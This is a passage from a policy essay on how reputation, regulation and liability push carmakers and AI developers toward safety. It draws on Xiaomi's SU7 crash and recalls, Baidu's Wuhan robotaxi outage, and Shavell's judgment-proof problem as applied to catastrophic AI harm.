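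Even so, the lost business was probably large compared with any likely damages. The cheapest SU7 cost 215,900 yuan, so 2,000 fewer sales meant at least 430 million yuan less revenue in one month. If compensation for the three deaths came to 10 million yuan, that would be less than a fortieth of the lost revenue. The lost profit would have been smaller, and some customers may only have delayed buying, but the lost sales still gave Xiaomi a stronger financial reason to act than one lawsuit would.

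Within three weeks, on 16 April 2025, the industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and told them to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also told them not to test or improve these systems through remote updates to customers' cars without approval, Insurance Journal reported. A police research centre warned that false advertising could lead to a fine of five to 10 times the cost of the advertisement, or to prison if it contributed to a fatal crash.

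Some of this would have happened anyway. The industry ministry had published the requirements on updates in February, before the crash, and had begun work in 2024 on GB 47955-2026, the mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The standard sets requirements for monitoring drivers, recording data and training users. The United Nations had already issued international rules on similar systems in March 2024. The crash may have made officials stricter or faster.

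In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s to change the driving software itself, because the motorway function might fail to recognise a danger, warn about it or respond properly in rare situations, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*. The recall covered nearly a third of the SU7s Xiaomi had delivered, and the company fixed the problem with a free remote update (Wu 2025, *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*). The fault described resembles what might have gone wrong in the Anhui crash, but the recall notice did not say that it caused the crash.

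Doors became a second safety issue. Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reports that regulators began drafting new rules for door handles after the March crash. In October 2025 another Xiaomi driver, whom police suspected of drunk driving, died in a burning car in Chengdu because bystanders could not open it. According to Gasgoo, the crash had cut the car's power, and its outside door releases were electronic with no mechanical backup. Xiaomi joined the August 2026 recall with about 390,000 cars, and China will ban concealed handles from 2027.

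By October 2026, Xiaomi was advertising its safety work. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, told a conference that the company had set up a safety research centre, a global safety department and an advisory board, and that more than 3,000 people worked on safety (Gasgoo's *Lei Jun*, 2026). These are the company's own claims, and a large safety staff does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. But the claims suggest that Xiaomi thought customers cared about safety.

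Reputation therefore seems to have put the fastest pressure on Xiaomi, and regulation seems to have produced the most specific changes. No court judgment or official finding of fault over the March crash appears to be public, so liability played at most a less visible part. Xiaomi's lawyers may well have advised that fixing a known weakness would reduce future claims, but even without that advice the company would have had to deal with a regulator and falling orders.

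Customers and regulators also pushed for different things. Customers can see a burning car with locked doors, so reputation gives companies a strong reason to fix failures that appear on video, but customers cannot easily tell whether a system recognises temporary barriers at night. The rules on updates and the Level 2 standard address those hidden risks better, and they apply to every carmaker, including those whose cars have not yet been filmed crashing.

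### Robotaxis and the power to stop them

Robotaxi companies depend more directly on officials, who can stop a whole service. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Fortune, 2026). Police said there were no reports of injuries, according to the AI Incident Database. However, CarExpert cites a report linking at least three road accidents to the outage.

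Baidu probably owed little compensation because few or no people were injured. The government's response cost the company much more. Three agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews, and the government stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The government had resumed issuing permits by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

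The suspension gave robotaxi companies a strong reason to avoid another mass failure, but it was poorly targeted. It stopped Pony.ai and WeRide from expanding because of a competitor's fault, though they could keep running their existing services. A company that expects to suffer for other companies' mistakes gains less from its own precautions. It may also be more willing to support common safety standards, since a careless rival can damage its business.

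In other robotaxi incidents, companies also lost some or all of their permission to operate long before a court could have decided who was liable. Hello's service in Zhuzhou was still closed six months after its car hit two pedestrians, and California took away Cruise's permits within weeks of its crash. In November 2026 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped all its rides on American freeways after California barred its cars from them, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

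Permits give companies a limited incentive to make machines safer. An official may hesitate to close a service that thousands of people use or that a city has promoted as a symbol of progress. Private Level 2 cars need no operating permit, so regulators have to use recalls and technical standards instead.

### Should the law protect innovation?

The usual argument for limiting liability is that fear of lawsuits delays machines that would save lives. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of self-driving cars in the United States, and conclude that the concerns are justified. If robotaxis would cause six crashes a year on trips where human taxi drivers would cause 10, each year of delay leads to four avoidable crashes. Nobody can identify the people whom robotaxis spare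 from crashes, so a jury sees only the person who was injured.

China's Supreme People's Court chose fault liability for AI services partly for a similar reason. Hong Wu (2026) defends the same rule on legal grounds in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*. Wu argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify strict liability, and that duties of transparency and disclosure can make it easier for victims to prove fault.

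Limiting a company's liability shifts the cost of crashes to other people. If the robotaxi company owes nothing for six crashes that cost 1 million each, the injured people and their insurers bear the 6 million. They are in effect subsidising the technology, although nobody asked them and they may never use it. A government that wants to encourage robotaxis could instead fund the subsidy from taxes, or require companies to contribute to a fund for victims.

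Strict liability need not hold back a safer machine if the same rule applies to the people it competes with. Under vehicle-keeper liability, a taxi company pays for 10 crashes if it uses human drivers and six if it uses robotaxis, which gives robotaxis an advantage of 4 million. The argument that strict liability holds back innovation is strongest where the law is stricter on machines than on the people they replace, which is one reason to be careful about special liability for self-driving cars.

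It is also stronger for chatbots than for cars. A provider is not paid for each illness its chatbot helps to prevent, so having to pay for every harmful answer could make it withdraw a service that did much more good than harm.

Liability seems less likely to stop deployment altogether than some fear, at least for large companies. Waymo was expanding quickly in a country where juries can award enormous damages, and it was a regulator that took its cars off California's freeways. Smaller companies and their suppliers may be more easily discouraged, as the study of medical implants suggests.

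### Harm larger than a company's assets

Crashes happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost, and a large company can usually pay for each one. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the responsible company's total assets. For example, an AI model could help someone attack a power grid, or a faulty update could make thousands of cars fail on the same night.

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) finds that companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care, because they ignore any loss beyond what they own. They also engage in the dangerous activity too often, because they do not bear its full cost.

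Suppose a developer with assets of 10 billion yuan releases a model that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 1 trillion yuan of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion yuan a year, but the developer can lose only 10 billion, so its expected payment is 10 million a year. A safeguard costing 100 million yuan would be well worth buying if it halved the risk, because it would prevent 500 million yuan of expected harm, but it would save the developer only 5 million.

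Stricter rules do not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Treble damages have no effect on a company that cannot pay single damages, and making claims easier to prove is of little use against a bankrupt defendant. The threat to a company's reputation is also limited, because it cannot lose more customers than it has. A large corporate group can make the problem worse by putting its riskiest business in a separate company with few assets.

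Legislators could require developers to hold more assets or buy insurance. Either requirement could help with moderately large accidents, but Shavell notes that such requirements can keep out companies that have few assets but would have done worthwhile work. Insurers may be unwilling to sell enough cover for the largest risks. They rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from the many customers who had no accident pay for the few who did. The Wuhan outage did little physical harm, but it was the kind of event insurers want to avoid because more than 100 cars failed together.

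Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability, but accepts that open release may increase the risk of misuse. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who shares a small tool and could never pay large damages. For a very powerful model, though, the exemption would remove the modest incentive liability gives the developer to make it safer, and the developer could not recall it after release.

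Rules that apply before release therefore matter more for catastrophic harm than for ordinary crashes. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce their risks, but its maximum fine of 30 million won is far less than a serious safeguard would cost. A regulator would have more influence if it could delay a release until the developer showed that the safeguard worked, much as GB 44721-2026 will keep a self-driving car off the market until its manufacturer has made a case for its safety.
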